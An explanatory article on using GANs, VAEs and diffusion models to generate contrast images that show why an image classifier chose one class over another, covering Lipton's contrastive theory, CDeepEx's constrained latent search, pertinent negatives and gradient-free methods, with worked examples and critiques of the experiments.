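# Using GANs and other generative models to explain why an image classifier chose class a and not class b

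## The question "why a and not b?" and what is needed to answer it

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Its decision depends on millions of learned numbers, none of which represents a rule a person could read, so researchers in explainable AI have built methods that tie a single decision to things visible in the picture. Most of these methods address the question "why this class?" A smaller family addresses "why this class and not that one?", often with a generative model, a network that produces images. The generative model redraws the input so that the classifier would choose the other class, and the viewer compares the two pictures.

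The target classifier is the classifier whose decision needs explaining. The source class, a, is the class it gave the image, rightly or wrongly. The contrast class, b, is the alternative the questioner has in mind. A contrast image is the redrawn picture, which the target classifier assigns to b or scores as equally likely to be a or b. Many papers call it a counterfactual.

When the target classifier labels a photograph "monarch", an explanation could cite the orange wings, black veins and dark border with white dots. This may all be true, but it doesn't explain why the label was not "viceroy", because viceroy butterflies have the same orange wings, veins and border. *MonarchNet* (2022), which introduced a set of photographs of monarchs and their look-alikes, attributes the resemblance to Müllerian mimicry, in which two well-defended species share a warning pattern. It gives the black line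 across the viceroy's hind wings as the main visual difference. A useful answer would therefore point out that this line is missing from the photograph.

### Fact, foil and difference

The philosopher Peter Lipton worked out why the two questions need different answers. His 1990 paper *Contrastive Explanation* starts from the view that explaining something means giving its causes. But most things have far too many causes. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton points out that oxygen and a spark both caused the fire, but normally only the spark explains it. He proposes that many why-questions have the form "why this rather than that?" He calls what happened the fact and what did not happen the foil, and the foil determines which causes count. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, but it does not explain why India had a famine when another country with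 the same drought did not. India's lack of food reserves might explain that.

Lipton's difference condition requires an explanation of why P rather than Q to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. David Lewis had earlier proposed a competing rule, that the explanation must cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. For example, Lewis explained why he visited Monash University rather than Oxford by citing an invitation from Monash. Lipton replies that if Oxford had invited Lewis too, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, since it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain the choice.

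Lipton models his condition on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike except for one possible cause. He adds that this comparison stands in for the experiment we would like to run, which compares a case with itself in a nearby possible world where the effect did not occur. Nobody can run that experiment on a patient or a famine, but one can come close with a classifier because it accepts any image. A contrast image is an attempt to do this. For example, one can make an image of the same butterfly, in the same pose and light, with a line across its wing, and run the classifier again.

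Two difficulties that Lipton raises also apply here. The first is that knowing the outcome was different does little to determine what would have led to it. If the match had not lit, we can't tell whether someone would still have struck it. Similarly, a classifier would label many different versions of one butterfly photograph "viceroy", so one needs a rule for choosing among them, usually closeness to the original. The second is that Lipton leaves open what an explanation requires when fact and foil differ in several ways at once, some of which counteract each other, as is normal with photographs.

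Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought this literature to computer science after surveying more than 250 publications on how people explain things. His running example is a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. "Six legs" is a complete answer to "why a beetle rather than a spider?", without any mention of eyes, wings or stingers. But it doesn't explain why the a picture was labelled a beetle rather than a bee or a fly, since they also have six legs. Miller also observes that giving two full explanations, one for each class, leaves the questioner to find the difference.

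Miller (2021) argues in *Contrastive explanation* that most methods for answering "why not?" questions return an altered input without making the difference explicit. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) makes a related distinction between counterfactual explanations, which identify a minimal change to the input that alters the outcome, and contrastive ones, which clarify the difference between two named outcomes. This distinction blurs when there are only two classes but matters when there are a thousand, because the smallest change that stops a picture from being classified as a monarch may turn it into a moth instead of b. A contrast image therefore has to target b specifically, and someone still has to explain what changed.

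### What the classifier computes

For each class k the last layer of a classifier produces a score $s_k$, which can be any real number and goes by the name of logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(k)=\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the highest score. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

$$\log p(a)-\log p(b)=\Big(s_a-\log\sum_j e^{s_j}\Big)-\Big(s_b-\log\sum_j e^{s_j}\Big)=s_a-s_b.$$

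The question "why a and not b?" is about an exact quantity, the logit of a minus the logit of b. This difference is positive when the classifier assigns a higher probability to a than to b, and zero when the two probabilities are equal.

*Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, by Xie, Li and colleagues, includes two examples that show how much the logit difference between a and b can vary. GoogleNet gave a picture of a screwdriver a probability of 0.49 for "screwdriver" and 0.38 for "syringe", a logit difference of about 0.25. ResNet50 gave another picture 0.839 for "cello" and 0.021 for "violin", a difference of about 3.7, so there is much more to explain in the second picture.

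The sum over all classes cancels out of the formula, so the difference does not depend on the scores of other classes. Probabilities of 0.049 and 0.038 also give a difference of 0.25, although other classes then hold more than nine tenths of the probability. An image lies on the decision boundary between a and b only if the two scores are equal and no other class scores higher. A method that only reduces $s_a-s_b$ to zero can therefore end at an image that the classifier would label neither monarch nor viceroy.

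Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?*, argue against explaining the score $s_a$ by itself. In a linear classifier, feature i contributes $w_{a,i}x_i$ to the score of class a, where $x_i$ is the value of the feature and $w_{a,i}$ is its weight for that class. Adding the same amount δ to the weight of feature i in every class changes every score by $\delta x_i$. Softmax cancels this shift, so all the probabilities stay the same. But the feature's contribution to $s_a$ has also changed by $\delta x_i$, and a suitable δ can give it any value. Its contribution to the difference $s_a - s_b$, which is $(w_{a,i}-w_{b,i})x_i$, stays the same.

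### Heat maps and what they leave out

The most common visual explanation is a heat map, which colours each region of the input by its importance for a class. Grad-CAM, a standard method, takes the grids of feature activations in a late layer of the network, weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, and adds up the weighted grids. When applied to one class at a time, it has the monarch problem. For the screwdriver picture, Xie and colleagues found the maps for "screwdriver" and "syringe" almost identical, so a person given both maps could hardly tell which label each belonged to.

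*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) modifies Grad-CAM by backpropagating a loss between the predicted class P and the contrast class Q. The resulting gradients measure how the network would have to change to classify the image as Q, and they serve as the Grad-CAM weights. On a photograph of a spoonbill, ordinary Grad-CAM highlights the body in answer to "why spoonbill?", while the contrastive map highlights the neck in answer to "why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?" For a bull mastiff, the contrastive map highlights the snout when the contrast class is a boxer, and the whole face when it is a golf ball or a minibus. Most of the other 999 ImageNet classes give much the same map as the golf ball and minibus. The contrast adds information only when b closely resembles a, much as Lipton required fact and foil to share most of their history.

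Subtracting the map for one class from the map for the other takes less computation. In the screwdriver picture, this leaves the handle as evidence for "screwdriver" and the shaft as evidence for "syringe".

Such maps pick out regions that matter to the decision. Wang and Wang used a photograph of a black-footed albatross to which a classifier assigned a probability of 0.731 for "northern fulmar" and 0.221 for the correct species. Blurring the regions that a map marks as counting against "albatross" should raise the albatross probability. When they blurred the regions marked by ordinary Grad-CAM, that probability fell to 0.013. It rose to 0.835 when they used their contrastive version, which compares a class with a weighted mix of all the others.

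Still, the spoonbill map shows only a red patch on the neck. A viewer has to know already that a flamingo's neck is longer and S-shaped, because the map does not show it. *Explaining in Style* (2021), which introduced a generative method called StylEx, makes the general point that heat maps can show where a change would affect the decision but not what the change would be. It adds that they work poorly for properties that have no particular location, such as size or colour. *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2024) gives an imaginary case in which every circle in the training pictures is twice as large as every square, and the classifier has learned to go by size. A heat map would highlight the object whether the classifier used size or shape, whereas contrast images would show the square growing and the circle shrinking. For the monarch,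 a heat map could at best mark the hind wing, without showing the line that would have to be added there.

### Why changing the pixels directly fails

The obvious way to produce a counterfactual image is by optimisation. Given a classifier f and an image x, an optimiser searches for the image x′ closest to x for which f(x′) = b. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter et al., 2017) popularised this method for explaining automated decisions such as loan refusals. In its simplest form for images, the method computes the gradient of the score for b with respect to every pixel, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats until the classifier outputs b.

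Searching over pixels by following the classifier's gradient quickly flips its decision, but the picture looks the same as before. Dombrowski and colleagues show a portrait that a classifier labels "not blond". After the search, the classifier is highly confident that the hair is blond, and the difference between the two portraits resembles unstructured noise. An adversarial change like this flips the decision without altering anything a person would see as meaningful. Their explanation uses the manifold hypothesis, which assumes that real photographs fill only a thin, curved sheet within the space of all possible pixel arrays. Training constrains the classifier on the sheet but leaves its behaviour elsewhere more or less arbitrary, so with high probability the gradient points straight off the sheet.

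Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations are solutions to the same optimisation problem. Wachter and colleagues had already called the adversarial image "a counterfactual by a different name" and suggested two ways to tell them apart. The first was a better measure of distance, which would favour changes to few variables. Browne and Swift reply that altering a single pixel, the sparsest possible change, is often enough to fool a network. The second was to rule out images that could not occur in the world, but adversarial images still work after someone prints them and photographs the print. Browne and Swift conclude that counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial examples because they refer to things that have meaning for people. A loan applicant can make sense of "If your income had been £45,000" because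 they understand income, whereas the value of one pixel has no meaning for them.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, agree that staying among realistic images is not enough, but they think Browne and Swift gave up on distance too early. They build a distance measure from the features of networks trained to resist adversarial changes. Others train the classifier itself this way. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) reports that the pixel search does produce meaningful changes when the classifier has had such training, but that the training somewhat reduces accuracy. Retraining also produces a different classifier, which is a more basic drawback for anyone who wants to explain one already in use.

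That leaves changing something other than pixels, and this is the job of the generative model.

### Generators, latent codes and inversion

A generator g turns a list of numbers z, the latent code, into an image g(z). The space of all such codes, called the latent space, usually has far fewer dimensions than the space of images. A code of 512 numbers is typical for one family of models, whereas a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels holds 196,608. Since the generator has learned to produce images that resemble its training photographs, one can adjust z, observe how the classifier's output f(g(z)) changes, and mostly stay close to realistic images. However, Zaher and colleagues warn that if the generator is sufficiently flexible, the search can still find adversarial changes among plausible-looking images.

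A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks trained together. The encoder maps a photograph to a small region of latent space, described by a mean and a spread. The decoder, which serves as the generator, turns a code drawn from that region back into the photograph. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and also pulls the codes towards a standard normal distribution, so that nearby codes decode to similar images. VAE images tend to be blurry, which is a problem if a and b differ only by a thin black line.

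In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a generator turns random codes into images, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell those images from real photographs. The two networks improve by training against each other. The generated images are sharp, and much of the work on contrast images uses a GAN called StyleGAN2. However, a basic GAN has no encoder, so it has no direct way to find the code for a given photograph.

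Diffusion models learn to remove noise. Training mixes a photograph $x_0$ with random noise ε in growing proportion,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly one towards zero as the step number t rises, and a network learns to predict ε from $x_t$. To make a new image, one starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, often under the guidance of a condition such as a text or the embedding of another image. Here the noise plays the part of the latent code, though it is much larger than a GAN's.

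To explain a decision about a real photograph, one first needs to find the code from which the generator reproduces that photograph, a step called inversion. With a VAE, one runs the encoder. With a GAN, one searches for the code by gradient descent or trains an encoder, as StylEx does. *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* (Chiquier, Avrech et al., 2025) describes two ways to invert a diffusion model. The first uses DDIM, a deterministic sampler that ties each image to a single noise map. It can be run backwards, but small errors accumulate over the steps. The second uses DDPM, a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, and solves for the noise each step must add for the chain to end at the given photograph.

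*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) writes the result of inversion as $g(E(x))\approx x$, where E is whatever procedure finds the code. The reconstruction is only approximate. If inversion loses the dots on the monarch's head, the contrast image will lack them too, and a viewer who compares it with the photograph may think their absence is part of the answer. It is safer to compare the contrast image with the reconstruction, provided the target classifier scores the reconstruction much as it scored the photograph.

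### The classifier's difference and the butterflies' difference

"Why monarch and not viceroy?" can be a question about a classifier or about butterflies. *Explaining in Style* states that it aims to explain what classifiers learn, including their biases, rather than the true label. Chiquier and colleagues want to teach people to tell similar classes apart. They compute the difference between monarchs and viceroys from photographs of the two species, and use classifiers only to choose how strongly to edit an image and to check the result. Their pictures show viceroys with a line across the wing and a smaller head with fewer dots.

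The two answers can differ. Suppose that most of the viceroys in the training photographs sat on willow leaves, and the target classifier learned to rely on the leaves. Such a feature is a shortcut, meaning that it correlates with the class in the data but isn't part of the class itself. A contrast image faithful to this classifier would change the foliage and might leave the wing unchanged. An entomologist would call that wrong, but it would show the classifier's developer that the classifier relies on the leaves.

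The opposite error, showing a difference that the classifier does not use, is harder to notice. A generator that has learned from photographs what viceroys look like will tend to draw the black line whenever it is steered towards viceroys, whether or not the classifier responds to the line. Wang and Wang caution that people tend to judge an explanation better when it matches what they expected to see, as a realistic viceroy does. To find out whether the line matters to the classifier, one has to add only the line, keep the leaves and everything else unchanged, and measure how far $s_a-s_b$ falls.

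## Searching a latent space for the image between two classes

The simplest way to use a generator is to leave it unchanged and search among its latent codes. One finds the code of the photograph in question and moves it in small steps until the target classifier's output changes as desired. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) gives a general form of the search:

$$\min_{z}\ \text{loss}\big(f(g(z)),\,b\big)+\lambda\,\text{reg}\big(g(z)\big)$$

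Here f is the target classifier and g is the generator. The loss is small when f assigns the image g(z) to b, and the second term, weighted by λ, penalizes unwanted properties such as distance from the original. If g returns its input unchanged, this is the search over pixels, which produces adversarial changes. The search is over latent codes instead when g is the decoder of a VAE.

*xGEMs* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2018) describes an early search of this second kind. The search starts from the code an encoder assigns to the photograph and follows the gradient to reduce a weighted sum of the classifier's loss for b and the difference between the new image and the photograph. It stops when the label switches to b. The method was defined for classifiers with two classes, where any image no longer classified as a is classified as b. With ten classes, the image may instead be assigned to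 one of the eight classes other than a and b.

### The nearest image that is equally a and b

To address this difficulty, *CDeepEx* (Feghahati, Shelton and colleagues, 2020) searches for the nearest latent code at which a and b are equally likely and every other class is less likely.

The method begins by inverting the photograph I to a starting code $z_0$. With a GAN, the search for this code starts at a random point and includes a small penalty for misclassification, because a reconstruction can look right and still receive a different label.

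The reconstruction $g(z_0)$ of the photograph $I$ is never perfect, so the method computes the residual $\Delta = I-g(z_0)$ and adds this same residual to every image the search generates. The classifier therefore receives $g(z)+\Delta$, which equals the original photograph at the starting code $z_0$. Adding the residual restores details lost in inversion, such as the dots on the monarch's head.

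Adding the residual works well only when it is small. If the search turns the butterfly's head, the residual still adds the dots in their old place. Feghahati and colleagues report that their residuals were too small for a person to see, but they also list visible residuals as a likely reason their GAN results vary somewhat from run to run.

The search itself is a constrained optimisation problem:

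$$\min_{z}\ \|z-z_0\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_a=s_b,\qquad s_a-s_k\ge\varepsilon,\qquad s_b-s_k\ge\varepsilon\quad\text{for every other class }k$$

Here s denotes the logits of the image $g(z)+\Delta$, and ε is a small margin. The paper states the constraints in log-likelihoods, but the difference between two classes' log-likelihoods equals the difference between their logits. The first constraint makes a and b tie, and the others keep all remaining classes scoring below both.

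Finally, the method subtracts one image from the other and overlays the difference on the input, with red showing what one would have to add and blue what one would have to remove. The residual appears in both images, so the subtraction removes it. For a handwritten 4 with 9 as the contrast class, the red region closes the gap at the top of the digit.

### How a third class gets in the way

A small example shows what the extra constraints do. Suppose the latent code has only two numbers, x and y, and the classifier has three classes with logits

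$$s_a=1-x,\qquad s_b=x,\qquad s_c=2x-y-0.3.$$

The photograph's code is (0, 0). For example, the image could be a handwritten 5, with 6 as b and 8 as c. Then x would be the stroke that closes the lower loop, which 6 and 8 share, and y would be the width of the gap at the upper right, which an 8 doesn't have.

Without the third-class constraints, the problem is to find the nearest point where 1 − x = x, which is (0.5, 0). On the way to that point, c's logit rises twice as fast as b's. It passes a's logit at x ≈ 0.43, before the logits of a and b are equal, and at x = 0.5 it is 0.7, while the other two are 0.5.

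With a margin of 0.1, the logit of c must not exceed 0.4 when x = 0.5. This requires y = 0.3, so the answer moves to (0.5, 0.3).

| Latent code | Distance from start | p(a) | p(b) | p(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the photograph | 0 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| (0.5, 0), without the constraints | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| (0.5, 0.3), with a margin of 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

The constrained search returns an image slightly farther from the photograph, but one that addresses the choice between a and b. Without the constraint, the search returns an image that the classifier would label 8, which does not explain a choice between 5 and 6.

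Feghahati and colleagues found the same thing with real digits. They ran the search with and without the third-class constraints and plotted the class likelihoods, averaged over their examples. Classes a and b ended up equally likely in both versions, but without the constraints a third class was consistently more likely than either. The resulting explanations often had strokes of an unrelated digit laid over them.

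They call the unconstrained version xGEMs, which is a little unfair. Their reimplementation aims for a tie between a and b, where a third class could still score higher than both. Joshi and colleagues continue until the classifier labels the image b, so no third class can be ahead. The comparison is better read as a test of the constraints than of xGEMs as published.

In the original work, however, the images can pass through a third class. Joshi and colleagues show a 5 changing into a 7, and the classifier labels the intermediate images 8 even though they already look like 7s to a person. They treat this as information about the classifier's boundaries, which is reasonable if the goal is to explore the classifier. But someone who asked only about 5 and 7 would have to work out which changes had to do with the 8.

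### Solving the constrained problem

Gradient descent minimises a function but cannot enforce constraints by itself. Adding the penalty $\tfrac{\rho}{2}h^2$ to the squared distance, where $h=s_a-s_b$, approximately enforces the constraint $h=0$. The minimum still violates the constraint slightly, because a small violation allows a shorter distance. A larger $\rho$ shrinks the violation but makes the function so steep in some directions that gradient descent becomes slow or unstable.

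The augmented Lagrangian method, which dates from around 1969, adds a second term for each constraint. Its weight, called a multiplier, grows for as long as the constraint remains violated:

$$L=\|z-z_0\|^2+\lambda h+\frac{\rho}{2}h^2+\frac{1}{2\rho}\sum_j\Big(\max\{0,\ \mu_j+\rho q_j\}^2-\mu_j^2\Big)$$

Each $q_j$ stands for one third-class constraint, for example $q_j=\varepsilon-(s_a-s_k)$, and is positive only when the image violates it. The maximum switches a constraint off when the image satisfies it comfortably. (The formula printed in the *CDeepEx* paper omits the margin and has the opposite sign inside the maximum, which would penalise the images one wants. The version above is the standard one.)

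The algorithm alternates between minimising L over z by ordinary gradient descent and updating the multipliers, replacing λ by $\lambda+\rho h$ and each $\mu_j$ by $\max\{0,\mu_j+\rho q_j\}$. Feghahati and colleagues start with ρ = 1 and raise it by 1% whenever a round leaves the violation at 24% or more of its previous size.

The two-number example shows why this helps. If the only constraint is the tie between a and b, then $h=1-2x$. With ρ fixed at 1 and λ starting at 0, the first minimum is at x = 1/3, short of 0.5. The remaining violation is 1/3, so λ becomes 1/3, and the next minimum is at x = 4/9 ≈ 0.444. The following two are at about 0.481 and 0.494. Each round removes two thirds of the error, so x approaches 0.5 without any increase in ρ. With a penalty alone, x would stay at 1/3 for ρ = 1, and reaching 0.4975 would require ρ = 100.

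In this example the logits are linear functions of the code, and there is one solution. With a real generator and classifier the logits are nonlinear, and the search may settle in a local optimum, a point that is better than those around it but isn't the nearest solution overall. Feghahati and colleagues acknowledge this. To test its effect, they repeated the search from three different GAN inversions of each digit, and judged the explanations visually consistent for most digits.

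### What the searches found

Feghahati and colleagues began with MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and a classifier with 99% accuracy. For each test digit, they asked why the label was not the second most likely class.

The paper also tests whether subtracting heat maps works as well as searching the latent space. The heat maps came from Grad-CAM, LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on copies of the image with some regions hidden, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network to the pixels. For each method, the map for b was multiplied by a weight and subtracted from the map for a, using weights from 0.005 to 2 in steps of 0.005. A difference map was kept only if imposing it on the digit lowered the probability of a and raised that of b, and the kept maps were then averaged.

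The results were still poor. LIME marked the gap that would turn a 5 into a 6 if filled, but it also marked many other changes. For a 3 against an 8, only the CDeepEx explanation was judged correct. Subtraction had worked for the screwdriver and the syringe, where the handle and the shaft were both in the picture, but a 3 differs from an 8 mostly in two strokes that are missing from the image.

#### A planted shortcut

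The most convincing experiment uses a classifier with a known defect. Feghahati and colleagues put a 6×6-pixel grey square in the top left corner of every 8 in the training data. The classifier then recognised only 5% of 8s without the square. When they added the square to all the test digits, the classifier labelled 77% of the non-8s as 8s.

For the question "why not 8?", the CDeepEx explanation showed a square in the top left corner. The heat maps tried in the paper did not show it.

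Here the right answer was known in advance, so judging the result doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what an 8 should look like. But the generator also had to be able to draw the square. A generator trained only on clean digits probably wouldn't have learned to draw it, and the paper doesn't specify which digits its generator was trained on. Someone looking for an unknown shortcut can't be sure that the generator can draw it.

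#### Hair colour and eyes

Feghahati and colleagues found another shortcut that they hadn't planted. They trained a classifier to sort portraits from CelebA, a large set of celebrity photos, into blonde women, dark-haired women and dark-haired men. There were too few blond men for a fourth class. The classifier reached 95% accuracy. They then asked why it had labelled a woman dark-haired and not blonde, and the other way round.

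The changes were mostly in the eyes. *Deep Contrastive Explanation* (Feghahati, 2020), a doctoral thesis on the same method, adds that the classifier also relied on eyebrows and on the hair at the sides of the face. Without the third-class constraints, the changes spread over the whole face and made it more masculine, because the third class was "dark-haired man". They also wrongly paired darker eyes with blonde hair.

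To test this disagreement, the researchers edited the eyes in a portrait of a dark-haired woman by hand, making them lighter in steps, as in CDeepEx's explanation, or darker, as in the unconstrained version's. Lighter eyes raised the probability of "blonde" and darker eyes did not.

Lightening the eyes doesn't come close to changing the classifier's answer from dark hair to blonde, although the thesis claims that it changes the reported hair colour. The scales on the thesis's plots run from 0.91 to 0.94 for the dark-haired class and from roughly 0.04 to 0.08 for the blonde one. Even between the extremes of those ranges, the logit difference falls only from about 3.2 to 2.4. The edit confirms that eye brightness affects the classifier's output, and in which direction, but leaves most of the difference between the two classes unexplained. This fits the thesis's mention of eyebrows and side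 hair better than the idea that the classifier had simply learned eye colour.

Joshi and colleagues had earlier tested whether hair-colour classifiers used gender as a shortcut. They trained one classifier on all the black-haired and blond people in CelebA, and another on data in which every black-haired person was a man and every blond person a woman. They then made a contrast image for each portrait and used a separate gender classifier to count how often apparent gender changed along with the hair. It changed in 17% of cases for the first classifier and 43% for the second. For blond women, the figures were 5% and 50%.

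The count can be used to compare two classifiers without interpreting any single picture, but it is hard to tell whether the classifier or the generator caused the changes in gender. Even with the first classifier, 45.5% of black-haired men changed gender as their hair was changed to blond. Blond men are rare in CelebA, so this classifier may have learned to associate blond hair with women, but a generator trained on the same portraits may have learned the same association.

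#### Does the answer come from the generator?

Feghahati and colleagues ran two experiments on this question. In the first, they kept the same generator and changed the classifier. They trained a digit classifier without any 8s, so its accuracy on 8s was 0%, then gradually added 8s to its training and saved copies when that accuracy reached 30%, 60% and 99%. For each copy, they asked why the same input digit was not an 8.

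The four explanations differed, so the generator was not simply producing its own version of an 8. For the classifier that had never seen an 8, the search from one starting point removed part of the upper curve, searches from two others closed it, and none closed the lower curve. At 99%, the explanations were consistent and close to what a person would draw. Feghahati remarks that they did not improve smoothly from 30% to 60%. This was an early example of a more general test, in which one alters the classifier and checks that the explanation changes accordingly.

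The second experiment explained the CelebA classifier with a new generator, trained on a different set of faces in which each face sits inside an oval. The explanations again pointed to the eyes, so the main finding held with a different generator. They also contained a faint outline of the oval, a trace of the generator's training data.

The search can also produce different explanations for two classifiers with the same accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, VGG16 and ResNet101 networks both scored 92%. To make an image of trousers equally likely to be classified as a coat, the search had to add two sleeves for VGG16 but only one for ResNet101. For a T-shirt and a shirt, it removed the short sleeves for VGG16 and subtly changed the surface of the fabric for ResNet101. Feghahati and colleagues conclude that VGG16 had learned more general concepts, but one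 or two pictures for each network are weak evidence for this.

#### What they judged by eye

Much of this evidence consists of pictures that the researchers interpreted themselves. They relied on visual inspection for the comparison with heat maps, the consistency across starting points, the series of four classifiers and the clothes. Their figures for accuracy and for the effect of the grey square describe the classifiers, and the likelihood curves describe the optimisation. Only the eye edit measured whether an explanation was right, and it covered a single portrait.

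Feghahati and colleagues chose digits partly because every reader knows what separates a 4 from a 9, which makes the explanations easy to judge. But this choice also favors explanations that match people's expectations, which the classifier may not share. They recognize part of this problem, pointing out that a change that makes no sense to a person exposes a fault in the classifier. If the change does make sense, the classifier may still have other faults, because the search returns only one of many changes that would have worked.

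In a small study in the thesis, Feghahati chose two similar digits from the Kannada script, gave them invented names, and asked participants to tell them apart over 20 trials. After each answer, one group learned only whether it was correct, a second also saw a Grad-CAM map, and a third saw an animation of the digit changing into the CDeepEx image. The groups, of 15 people each, averaged 9.71, 10.33 and 10.67 correct answers respectively. The one-sided p-value was 0.059 for CDeepEx against no explanation and 0.295 for CDeepEx against Grad-CAM. Feghahati counts the first as significant, using a threshold of 0.1. But guessing between two digits gives 10 correct answers out of 20 on average, so it is doubtful that any group learned much.

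None of the experiments used ImageNet, the usual benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes. Feghahati and colleagues explain that turning a chair into a dog means changing the entire image, and they were interested in finer distinctions. This justifies leaving out such different classes, but ImageNet also has many similar ones, such as cellos and violins or pairs of similar dog breeds. Before diffusion models, a more serious obstacle was the lack of generators that could both reproduce and edit such varied photographs.

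### Explaining by what is absent

Another line of work began with *Explanations based on the Missing* (2018), which borrowed two terms from medicine. A pertinent positive is a finding whose presence supports a diagnosis, and a pertinent negative is one whose absence supports it, as the absence of sputum and chills can. For a classifier, the pertinent negatives of an image are the fewest additions that would change the class it assigns. For example, a handwritten 3 is classified as a 3 partly because it lacks the horizontal line at the top right that would make it resemble a 5.

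In an image of white strokes on a black background, black means blank, so brightening a pixel adds something to the image. A colour photograph has no blank value. Brightening the pixels of a face adds no recognizable feature and can erase a dark one.

Luss, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, redefined addition in terms of attributes. They take a set of functions $A_i$, each of which measures how strongly an image shows one attribute, such as bangs or high cheekbones. To add is to increase some of these values without decreasing any. They search the latent space of a GAN or VAE for the code that minimises

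$$\gamma\sum_i\max\{A_i(x_0)-A_i(g(z)),0\}+\beta\sum_i|A_i(g(z))|-w\min\Big\{\max_{k\neq a}s_k-s_a,\ \kappa\Big\}+\eta\|x_0-g(z)\|^2+\nu\|z_0-z\|^2$$

The first term penalises any attribute that becomes weaker than in the original image $x_0$. The second keeps the number of added attributes small. The third rewards moving the image out of class a, but only until another class leads a by κ. The last two keep the new image close to the original in pixels and in latent space.

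This method differs from CDeepEx in its third term. The inner maximum runs over every class except a, so the search can settle on any other class, and the user can't choose b. The search also doesn't aim for a tie between a and the other class. *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020) notes that these pertinent negatives do not lie on the decision boundary, and Luss and colleagues set κ to 5, which favours images well beyond it. The two methods otherwise differ little. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that computing a pertinent negative is equivalent to computing a counterfactual.

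Attributes make it possible to state the explanation in words. Luss and colleagues trained a classifier on CelebA with eight classes, one for each combination of young or old, male or female, and smiling or not smiling. They chose eleven other attributes for the explanations, since explaining "not smiling" by the absence of a smile would be uninformative. The classifier labeled one face as not smiling because it lacked high cheekbones, which makes sense because smiling raises the cheeks. In another case, the search turned a young man into an old woman by adding brown hair, makeup and bangs.

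The photographs of skin lesions had no attribute labels, so the attributes came from a VAE whose latent dimensions tend to vary independently. Ten dimensions were picked out that corresponded to size, roundness, darkness and the sharpness of the border. In one explanation, the classifier chose melanoma and not mole because the lesion was not rounder. Dermatologists also treat asymmetry as a sign of melanoma.

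The words in an explanation are only as reliable as the functions that detect the attributes. Luss and colleagues trained a small network for each facial attribute, with accuracies ranging from 93.5% for grey hair to 63.7% for an oval face. "Oval face" nevertheless appears in two of their five main examples. The rule against removing attributes is only a penalty, and the search sometimes breaks it. In one example, the search changed a woman into a man partly by removing her bangs.

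Luss and colleagues asked 200 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, in two surveys of 100, to rate how useful they found explanations of CelebA predictions. Their method scored slightly higher than LIME and Grad-CAM, and the second survey showed that the advantage came from the pertinent negatives. These were the only explanations that stated the answer in words, so the ratings may reflect a preference for text over coloured patches as much as a preference for contrast. The surveys did not test whether the explanations helped people predict the classifier's decisions.

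### Searching without gradients

All the methods so far need the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to its input. That gradient is unavailable if the classifier runs on someone else's server or is a decision forest, but one can still send the classifier images and read its outputs.

The earliest approach was to try codes near the original. Feghahati describes a 2018 method by Zhao, Dua and Singh that perturbs the code at random, decodes the results, and widens the range until the classifier gives one of them a different label. If several do, it keeps the nearest. Zhao, Dua and Singh called the result a natural adversarial example, which supports Browne and Swift's view that adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations solve the same problem. The search stops at any new label, so it can't be used to turn a 7 into a 9 specifically. *Counterfactual Explanation via Search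 in Gaussian Mixture Distributed Latent Space* (2023) describes a similar method from 2020 that searches growing spheres in the latent space of a conditional VAE.

Blind sampling needs more queries as the number of latent dimensions grows, and evolutionary search makes better use of each query. ABELE, the method from *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (2020), encodes an image and uses a genetic algorithm to generate similar latent codes. It decodes each one and uses only the label the classifier assigns. It then learns a simple model of the local decision from this neighbourhood of similar images, some with the original label and some with others.

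Barbalau, Cosma and colleagues (2020) compared such a search with gradient descent in *A Generic and Model-Agnostic Exemplar Synthetization Framework for Explainable AI*. Their search starts with 50 random codes and keeps the ten whose images bring the classifier's output closest to a chosen set of probabilities. It then makes two copies of each of these ten codes, alters them by adding random noise mixed with a share of the last change that helped, and selects again. They ran each method 1,000 times on a classifier of facial expressions, aiming for a confidence above 95%.

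| Method | Successful runs | Average calls to the classifier | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | 955 | 378 | 3.77 s |
| Evolutionary search with momentum | 1,000 | 263 | 0.12 s |

In its 45 failures, gradient descent got stuck in a local optimum. The evolutionary search is less likely to get stuck because it starts from many points and takes random jumps. It is also much faster per call because it can evaluate many codes at once and doesn't compute gradients.

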